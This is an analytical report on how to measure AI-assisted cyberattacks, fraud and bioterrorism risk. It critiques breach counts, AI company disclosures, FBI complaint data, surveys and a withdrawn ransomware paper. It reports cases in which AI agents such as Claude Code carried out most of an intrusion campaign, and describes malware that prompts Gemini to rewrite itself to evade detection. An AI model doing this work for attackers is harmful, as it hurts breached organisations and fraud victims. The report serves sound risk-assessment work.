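Investigators can often reconstruct a cyberattack stage by stage. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such reconstructions to look for the stages that hold attackers back. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They used these and other incident records to help choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malicious software. They then looked for bottlenecks using a study in which experts compared the costs of different stages in past attacks, along with detailed breach records from Mandiant, Google's security firm.

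The 12,000 attempts show what attackers wanted AI to do, such as researching a target, fixing malicious code or writing more persuasive emails, but not how many attacks succeeded or where the others failed. One of the main datasets covers how known hacking groups of the kind governments often sponsor used Google's Gemini, so ordinary criminals may be under-represented. The evidence about bottlenecks comes from the breach records and the experts.

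Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck by how much time, effort and knowledge it takes, so it can be a step that most attackers complete. They argue that the main danger from AI is that it could make the most demanding stages much easier. Suppose finding and exploiting a software flaw takes 90 of the 100 hours an attack requires. If AI halves that time, it saves 45 hours, compared with 5 hours for halving the time spent on everything else. They propose tracking such savings across a "basket" of common attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

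*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. The paper concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale. That conclusion is out of date, because newer models can take over an undefended company network by themselves. The paper's criticism of existing tests has held up better. It found that evaluators concentrated on exploiting flaws and paid too little attention to studying the target, evading detection and keeping access to a network.

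### The 2017 leak of NSA tools

The Shadow Brokers' release of stolen National Security Agency tools in April 2017 was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor while leaving most others alone. Hackers' motives and other skills stayed roughly the same, but they now had access to what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit works against widely used software, gives an attacker extensive remote control of a machine, and can spread without anyone clicking on anything.

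Two destructive worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, used the leaked tools. WannaCry struck in mid-May, about four weeks after the leak, and NotPetya in late June, a little over ten weeks after it. Halstead and Righetti say both appeared within two months, which is slightly too short for NotPetya. Their list of major worms has none between 2008 and 2017, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing elite exploits is the main bottleneck for destructive worms. The experts and superforecasters they surveyed broadly agreed that it is much harder than the other tasks, often by a factor of ten or more. But each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. They had also read an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's report before answering, so their agreement is not fully independent.

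The leak shows most clearly what states could do with the exploits, because both worms came from governments that already had skilled staff. The exploits were also effective because many organisations had not installed the fix Microsoft had released a month before the leak. A leak of similar tools would do less damage if most computers were up to date.

This bottleneck may now be weakening. Before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, the median expert in the survey expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative and think a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, might already enable that many hackers to do so. If it did, the number of major worms would depend more on hackers' other skills, how quickly organisations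 update their software and how many people want to cause damage.

### Moving stolen money

A fraudster with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) argues that this is the harder part, because American banks can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer. Thieves therefore use money mules, people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that is hard to reverse. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. If a gang has only enough mules to empty 20 accounts a week, an AI that steals 1,000 more passwords won't increase its weekly takings.

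Criminals also need accomplices they can trust. *Cybercriminal Networks, Social Ties and Online Forums* (Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol, 2017) studied 18 criminal investigations into phishing and malware networks and found that social ties still played an important part in how most of the networks began and grew, although online forums helped some find partners faster. A chatbot can write a recruitment message, but it can't easily replace a friend who will put stolen money through a bank account.

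Investment and romance scams avoid part of this problem because victims send the money willingly, often in cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover. The scammers must keep each victim's trust, sometimes through several payments. AI could reduce this work, but the scammers must still turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend. If they can launder only $1 million a month and AI helps them bring in $3 million a month, they can't safely use the other $2 million until they find more launderers.

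## Reported cases of AI-assisted attacks

Criminals and government hackers already use AI in real attacks, and by late 2026 security agencies in several countries were warning about AI agents that automate parts of a break-in. Published cases come from AI companies, the agencies and firms that investigate attacks, and public databases. None of these sources gives a rate of AI-assisted attacks. The agencies' warnings about AI contain almost no counts, and the clearest count of breaches, from Japan, doesn't record whether the attackers used AI.

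### How a case gets into the record

An AI company usually finds a case when its software flags suspicious conversations or an outsider sends a tip. Staff then read the account's history, ban the user and sometimes publish a description. They can see what the user asked for and what the model produced, but often not whether the code worked or the victim paid. They also can't see people who use a competitor's model or run a downloaded one on their own computers, so they probably miss many cases. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers have been combining hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

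Security agencies and firms learn of attacks from victims, who notice a break-in and report it or hire investigators. Investigators reconstruct the attack from the traces left behind, but they rarely see the attacker's screen, so they often have to infer that AI was involved. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of AI use. Ordinary automated tools can also work quickly, so speed alone is weak evidence. Intrusions that nobody notices or reports don't enter these records.

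Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors count multiple articles about the same event as one incident. The OECD runs a monitor that scans news stories automatically. Both are useful for finding examples, but a deepfake of a celebrity is much more likely to make the news than a small firm's stolen customer list. The number of entries therefore depends on press coverage as well as on how many incidents occur.

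### Why a banned account is not an attack

Suppose an AI company bans 1,000 accounts for hacking-related requests in a year. Some people hold several of these accounts, and many of the accounts belong to people who asked a question and did nothing more. If one account in 50 led to a real attack, the bans would correspond to 20 attacks. To estimate the total, the company would also need to know what share of such attackers it catches. If it catches half, its models played a part in 40 attacks, and if it catches one in 20, they played a part in 400. The company can investigate the accounts it has found, but it has no direct way to count the ones it missed.

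A rise in bans is just as hard to interpret, because the company may have gained customers, built a better detector or started banning people for milder requests. Google DeepMind analysed 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of users since February 2024. The total combines hacking with scams and political influence campaigns, and a network can be a handful of accounts or a large operation. It includes only the networks that OpenAI found and chose to describe.

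### What AI companies have reported

Anthropic's reports contain the most detailed cases. In August 2025 the company described a criminal who used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data. Claude helped break into the networks, choose which files to take and decide how much money to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Victims can refuse to pay, so the amounts demanded are not a measure of losses.

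The second case, from November 2025, involves a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

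The two reports' counts shouldn't be added together, because the 17 organisations in the first case were victims, while the 30 in the second were targets, most of which the group apparently failed to break into. The 80% to 90% figure is AI's share of the work in one campaign. It doesn't mean that AI caused 80% to 90% of the harm, or that the group would have failed without it.

Several security researchers doubted the November report because Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could use to check for the same attackers, and because the hacking tools were ordinary. Some also found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the model than legitimate users did. That last doubt is weaker now, since Claude Code needed only simple instructions to solve every challenge in RAND's 2026 follow-up. The complaint about evidence still stands, because outsiders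 have only Anthropic's account of how many organisations the group attacked and how much the AI did alone.

Most of OpenAI's cases are less dramatic. Its October 2025 report described Russian-speaking users developing malware. The model refused openly malicious requests but wrote pieces of code that also have innocent uses. OpenAI concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new abilities from its models. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but security agencies were still saying much the same a year later.

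In November 2025, Google reported on malicious programs that contact an AI model while running. One, PromptSteal, came from a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, which used it against Ukraine. Another, PromptFlux, prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code to avoid detection. Google said PromptFlux was still experimental and couldn't yet break into a victim's network. Both might appear as "AI malware" in a list of incidents, though only PromptSteal had a known target.

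Cloud providers can sometimes see more of an attack's outcome. In February 2026, Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group, who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and moved on when a target was well defended. This case fits the argument that AI has so far mainly increased the number of attempts. A skilled team could have broken into any one of those devices without AI, but would have needed much longer to try so many.

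Someone caught each of these cases and considered it worth publishing, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI-assisted attacks succeed. Reports are unlikely to include attackers who used AI badly and gave up, or those who succeeded without being noticed.

### Chatbots and explosives

Investigators have confirmed that people who carried out bombings consulted chatbots. On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring several people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI replied that the model had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

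Seized phones and chat records are unusually good evidence that the attackers used AI, but much weaker evidence that AI was decisive. Anders Breivik built a bomb without a chatbot, so AI was not essential for that kind of attack. To judge whether it mattered in Las Vegas or Palm Springs, investigators would need to know what each attacker had already learned elsewhere and whether the chatbot's answers changed the plan. Both cases involved explosives, which are much easier for a lone attacker to make than a biological weapon.

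### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The most widely criticised estimate of AI's share of attacks concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups using AI carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security company. The paper's full title describes 80% of ransomware attacks as "AI-driven", which is a much stronger claim than saying that groups using AI carried them out.

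The 2,272 attacks are the combined total for eight criminal groups, so Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by any group they had labelled an AI user. In the burglary example, this would be like finding that a crew once used the lock-picking kit and then counting all its burglaries that year as kit burglaries.

The labels had little support. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that the US government advisories the paper cites as evidence never mention AI. The paper counts 314 attacks by the group Akira, all from 2024, but it cites a web page predicting that Akira would begin AI-driven attacks in 2025. The case for including FunkSec was stronger, because the security firm Check Point had described it as AI-powered, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks (2.6%).

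The total of 2,811 equals the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups in a later table, so it apparently leaves out every other ransomware group. If so, 80.83% is the share of those ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. That table's heading labels all ten groups "AI associated", which would raise the share to 100%. The paper also gives the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although they spread using stolen exploits.

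Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it had no evidence for labelling almost every major group an AI user. MIT Sloan had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025 and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare. MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine, a technology news site.

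By then the figure had spread. In September, Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the number came from "comprehensive, real-world data". The data on the attacks may well have been real, but the claim that AI powered them was unsupported, and a reader who saw only the percentage could not have known that.

An attacker can use an AI agent to find a device that lacks the latest security fixes, so tracing a break-in to such a device doesn't rule out AI. Beaumont therefore goes too far in the other direction by saying that AI ransomware "is not a thing". In the same passage, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont says that investigators still trace most break-ins to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and devices without those fixes.

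Reading general breach statistics as evidence of AI-assisted attacks can overstate AI's role. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual breach report to support a trend towards such attacks. In that report, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. AI makes flaws easier to find and exploit, so the increase is consistent with that trend, but the figure measures how attackers got in, not what tools they used.

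### The warnings of autumn 2026

By November 2026, agencies had begun reporting that they regularly dealt with AI-assisted attacks. Most of their warnings concern "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. Some of these programs, such as Artex, resemble the tools companies use to test their own defences.

At the 2026 CYBERUK conference, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, said that the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. That rate had held fairly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). On 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November,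 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) still reported no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but did not quantify it. The agency said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, that none of the weaknesses were new and that basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

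These statements don't necessarily conflict. The reports of AI-assisted attacks may have taken weeks to reach the NCSC. Attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so AI-assisted attacks could rise while the total stayed level. An increase in small incidents wouldn't necessarily change the number of nationally significant ones. Without figures for each, we can't tell how much the total rose, if at all.

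CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that the agency, which protects US civilian government networks, had responded to "numerous incidents" by November. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says that the frameworks let attackers use the same techniques against more organisations, faster. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached.

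On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted organisations around the world since at least October. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence", as a Trump administration executive order requires. It based the warning on its investigations and on reports from victims. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the people responsible. Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued similar alerts by 1 December, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

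Many agencies report that AI-assisted attacks have increased, and they are unlikely to all be wrong. But they share intelligence and read the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than as many separate investigations would be. They also use words like "numerous" and "marked," which don't help an analyst choose a number for a risk model. A "marked" rise could be from 5 incidents to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

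### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published much better numbers. Companies there must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the news site Nippon.com, explains that the commission released preliminary statistics for the first time in autumn 2026. The September and full-year figures in the table also appear in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The last column gives the daily average for each figure.

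| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reported breaches in October was five times September's and about 15 times the previous year's average. The 16 days counted in October account for 40% of all reports since April. The count excludes financial and telecommunications companies, so the total number of breaches was probably higher.

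One attack can produce many reports, though, because many companies keep data with the same cloud providers. It is increasingly common for an attack on a provider to affect several of its customers, according to *Double Trouble*. Breaches through outside contractors have also surged, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If ten attacks on providers each led 50 customers to file a report, they would account for 500 of October's 830 reports. The other 330 would still amount to about 21 a day, twice the September rate. Shared providers could explain much of the jump, but they would have to account for about 670 of the reports to explain all of it.

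The number of people affected is even less reliable as a measure of attacks. The reports since April count about 260 million people affected, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were affected by more than one breach. Six incidents affected more than 10 million people each, and one more breach of that size would change the total far more than hundreds of small ones.

The commission's figures also don't show which tools the attackers used. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI, without giving a share. The timing fits the British and American warnings, and AI is a plausible reason for the sudden increase. But calling all 830 reports AI-assisted would repeat the mistake in the ransomware paper, and even the increase over September could include attacks that didn't involve AI.

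### How counts can rise without more attacks

Better detection alone can raise the number of recorded cases. Suppose burglars use the lock-picking kit in 40 burglaries every month, and the police recognise its marks in only 4 of them. After a training course, they recognise 30. Recorded kit burglaries rise more than sevenfold, although the actual number hasn't changed. The warnings of autumn 2026 could have a similar effect, because the FBI's warning describes the traces that Artex leaves. Investigators can now identify the tool in cases they would once have recorded as ordinary break-ins, and may find it in older cases too.

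Some attackers are also easier to detect than others. The NCSC says current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. For now, AI-assisted attacks may make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter. If attackers switch to them, the number of recorded cases could fall while the actual number continues to rise.

Changes in reporting can have just as large an effect. When a government makes reporting compulsory, breaches that companies would have kept quiet begin to appear in the statistics. Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents promptly, so disclosure counts from before and after that date aren't comparable. Japan made reporting compulsory in 2022, so a new legal duty probably doesn't explain its October surge. The FBI began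 a campaign in December 2026 that aims partly to "streamline reporting", according to Zurier (2026) in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. If it works, the FBI will hear about more intrusions even if the number of attacks stays the same.

News coverage can prompt companies to look for breaches they would otherwise have missed. In late October, Sony Life Insurance, the retailer Don Quijote and the game publisher Bandai Namco announced possible leaks on the same day. Other Japanese companies probably checked their systems after seeing such announcements, and some may have found intrusions from months before. Because the commission counts reports as they arrive, an old intrusion found in October would add to October's total.

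Attention can also create false suspicions. After widespread technology failures in the United States in autumn 2026, officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cyber incident. A database that relied on the first news stories could have recorded several attacks that never happened.

Researchers could separate these effects if agencies also published when each intrusion began and when the victim reported it, whether several reports came from one attack, and what evidence pointed to AI. A steady sample of incidents, examined the same way each month, would also help, because changes in publicity or reporting rules would affect it less. Japan's figures come closest to this, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often AI was involved without a record of the attackers' tools.

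## Counting frauds that used AI

In 2025 the FBI began counting how many of the online crime complaints it receives mention AI. About 2% did, and they accounted for about 4% of reported losses. Because the count depends on what victims write, the true share of frauds that used AI could be higher or lower. British police record a much smaller share, and a US survey found a larger one, partly because they define AI-related fraud differently.

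### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from the public about fraud, hacking, extortion and other online crimes. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first with a section on AI. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3%). The table gives the main types.

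| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
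| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make fake videos of celebrities endorsing an investment. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to trick a company into sending money. Few complaints about this fraud mention AI, but the average loss in those that do is about $224,000. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million.

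The average AI-related complaint reports a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference arises because investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, make up a large share of AI-related complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average loss is about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 for all complaints.

Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, far below the 80% in the withdrawn MIT paper. But a company with locked files is unlikely to know what tools the attacker used, so the complaint count is also weak evidence of how often attackers use AI.

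The breakdown is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints in the FBI's full list of crime types add up to 13,496, about 40% short of the total, with losses of $799 million. Many complaints apparently have no crime type, since the types cover only about three-quarters of the million complaints overall. But the FBI says that the AI label is available only after someone has selected a type. Two FBI tables also give different figures for AI-related losses involving cryptocurrency, $659 million and $742 million.

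### What makes a complaint AI-related

The FBI's definition is broad: "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." Someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised AI-run trading would probably mention AI, even if the fraudsters had written every message themselves. A buyer who paid for an AI program that never arrived might mention it too. The FBI's figures don't separate such cases from those in which a fraudster used a deepfake. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a mention of AI can't confirm that the fraudsters used it.

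Even when a fraudster used AI, the fraud might have worked without it, as the human experts' results in the 2024 phishing experiment suggest.

The count also misses cases in which the victim didn't recognise AI. The FBI says the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams demonstrates that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That doesn't follow, because total losses would also far exceed reported AI losses if most investment scammers didn't use AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It is a floor only if losses to AI scams that victims didn't recognise as such exceed losses in complaints that mention AI for reasons other than the scammer's use of it.

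Many victims also never contact the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), which surveyed 5,173 US adults and was funded by banks, technology companies and others, found that only 13% of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. The FTC, which collects consumer complaints, recorded $16 billion in losses in 2025. Adding that to the FBI's total would count some losses twice, because about 4% of the victims in Gallup's survey reported to both agencies.

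Under-reporting makes the $893 million total too low, but it changes AI's share only if victims of AI scams report at a different rate from other victims. Gallup found that victims reported 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more to federal authorities, but only 3% of those costing less than $125. AI-related complaints involve larger losses on average, so the FBI may well hear about a larger share of AI scams than of other scams. In that case, 2.2% would overstate the share of all scams whose victims would mention AI.

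People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. Older victims may be less likely to recognise that AI was used, or fraudsters may use it more often against younger people.

### Figures from Britain and Africa

The City of London Police (2026), which leads the national police response to fraud, uses a somewhat narrower definition: reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, these reports rose from 193 in the financial year 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. As in the United States, investment fraud was the largest category.

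Report Fraud (2026), the national reporting service, puts total fraud losses in 2024–25 at £2.6 billion. AI-related reports therefore accounted for about 0.05% of losses that year. If the total stayed the same in 2025–26, the share rose to about 0.4%, less than a tenth of the FBI's 4.3%.

The gap remains within investment fraud. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) gives 34,673 reports and £879.8 million in losses for the calendar year. Even if all 956 AI-related reports were about investment fraud, they would be only about 3% of those reports and 1% of the losses. The FBI's equivalent figures are 6% and 7%.

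Fraudsters probably don't use AI ten times as much against Americans as against Britons, especially since Report Fraud says 70% of fraud has an international element. The definitions could explain part of the difference. A complaint about a fake AI trading fund fits the FBI's definition, but a British victim of the same kind of fraud might not call AI a factor.

The fivefold rise in British reports may partly reflect changes in reporting, rather than fraudsters using AI five times as often. Victims have heard more about deepfakes, and Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, partway through the second year. The police say that more fraud was not the only reason investment fraud reports rose 31% in 2025.

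*AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a share for Africa more than 20 times the FBI's share of complaints. A gap that large probably reflects different ways of counting as well as any real difference between the regions, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the other region.

Some headline figures include fraud that had nothing to do with AI. International Business Times UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) reports £1.28 billion in UK payment fraud losses in 2025 alongside banks' warnings about deepfakes. The article's web address calls this the cost of "AI-driven fraud", but the figure covers all payment fraud.

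### How a few answers can dominate a survey

Surveys can reach victims who never file a report. Gallup asked respondents who described a scam about its specific features, and 12% said it involved AI or a deepfake. That is more than five times the AI share of complaints to the FBI, perhaps because a direct question prompts people to mention AI when they otherwise wouldn't. Respondents may also guess wrongly that a scam did or didn't use AI.

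Estimating losses from a survey is much harder, as *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains. If researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether or not the claim is true. Mistakes and lies don't average out, because a reported loss can't be below zero but has no upper limit.

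In 2006 the FTC surveyed nearly 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two of the answers, one of which claimed a loss of $999,999 from "theft of intellectual property". Including both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and more than tripled it.

The problem is worse for rare crimes. If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 will find only about 20 victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses are as unequal as American household wealth, about half of the estimated losses will come from a single victim. If a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported cases could be invented. Victims may also be more willing than other people to take part. If they are five times as likely to respond, a survey will overstate the crime rate about fivefold.

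Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median. They say that if the ratio is higher than it is for American household wealth, about four, a reliable estimate would need an impractically large sample. In Gallup's survey the mean loss was $5,578 and the median $500, a ratio of 11.

Gallup estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025. Each respondent represents about 50,000 adults, so one answer of $100,000, counted in full, would add about $5 billion to the estimate. Gallup sampled at random and surveyed five times as many people as in Florêncio and Herley's example, which reduces the risk of such errors but doesn't remove it. The estimate can also be too low, because a survey may miss the few people with the largest losses.

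Other surveys differ widely from Gallup's, even on the number of victims:

| Survey | Americans affected | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 15 million | $68 billion |
| F-Secure, 2025 | 40 million | – |
| Aspen Institute analysis, 2024 | 87.5 million | $42.7 billion |

The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) reports almost six times as many victims as Gallup but lower losses, partly because the two used different definitions. Gallup counted people who lost money because a scammer deceived them, and its losses include money they later recovered. The Aspen Institute counted anyone who reported experiencing a scam, but included only losses that nobody refunded. The F-Secure figure comes from a security company's survey of 10,000 consumers. According to TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient*, only 52% of the victims in that survey lost money.

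A survey of deepfake losses would be even less reliable. About 10% of Gallup's respondents described a scam in their household, and 12% of those said it involved AI, which comes to roughly 60 people. A national loss estimate based on 60 people could depend mostly on two or three of them. The 12% figure is more reliable because each answer counts once, however large the loss, but it still depends on victims' ability to recognise AI.

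### Did AI cause the rise in losses in 2025?

Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, but they had been growing quickly for years.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Growth was fastest in 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. The 2025 increase was smaller than in three of the previous four years, so there is no sudden jump to attribute to AI. AI could still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed further without it.

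The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), so the number of complaints rose 17% in 2025, while the average loss rose only about 7%. Some of the extra complaints may come from greater willingness to report.

Losses involving cryptocurrency made up about half of the increase. They rose 22% to $11.4 billion, adding about $2 billion to a total that grew by $4.3 billion. Cryptocurrency investment scams alone added about $1.4 billion. Losses that didn't involve cryptocurrency grew faster, by about 31%.

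Cryptocurrency and AI can both contribute to the same fraud. Most of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, and a gang that takes payment in cryptocurrency may use AI to find victims and talk to them. The cryptocurrency total may also include some losses twice, because people who pay a fake recovery firm sometimes report their original loss again.

The $893 million in AI-related losses equals about a fifth of the increase. Complaints that mention AI would explain that much of it only if all of those losses were new in 2025 and AI caused every one. Neither is likely. The FBI didn't use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can calculate how much AI-related losses grew. AI that victims didn't notice could also have contributed to the increase.

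Growing losses among complainants aged 60 and over account for much more of the rise, about two-thirds of it. Their losses grew 59% to $7.7 billion, of which $352 million, or 4.5%, came from AI-related complaints. That share is close to the one for all ages.

### Forecasts of AI fraud losses

Deloitte's Center for Financial Services made the best-known consultancy forecast, predicting in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion in total losses reported to the FBI that year, so the forecast covers fraud in general, including fraud that doesn't use AI. The $40 billion therefore isn't directly comparable to the AI-related losses the FBI counted for 2025, which were about one forty-fifth as large.

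The forecast implies growth of about 34% a year. Losses reported to the FBI grew faster between 2020 and 2023, by about 44% a year. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate of 26%, they would reach about $33 billion in 2027. So even if losses reach $40 billion, most of the increase could just continue the earlier trend. To estimate AI's contribution, a forecaster would also have to estimate what losses would have been without it.

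Official forecasts can be more cautious. The UK's National Assessment Centre considers it "almost certain" that criminals will increasingly use generative AI for fraud. This is a forecast of adoption, and losses could rise much less than adoption if fraudsters mainly use AI to replace paid staff, or if they still can't find enough money mules to move what they steal.

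## Estimates of AI-assisted bioterrorism

Nobody has caused an epidemic through a terrorist attack, so estimates of the risk come from modeling and surveys. In the most detailed model, the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, and it would rise to about 1% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus. Median survey estimates are similar, but individual answers can differ by a factor of 100 or more. The largest laboratory trial so far found no sign that AI gives beginners the necessary skill.

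### Righetti's six factors

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI combines the estimates of intent and operational success described earlier with four other factors:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

This is a longer version of the formula that multiplies actors, attempts, success and harm. People and intent give the number of attempts, while the two success rates and escalation give the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, and escalation is the chance that a released virus causes one. The term "lone attacker" includes groups of up to five people, if no state or terrorist organisation directs them.

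The table shows Righetti's main estimates, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Factor | Biologists with doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
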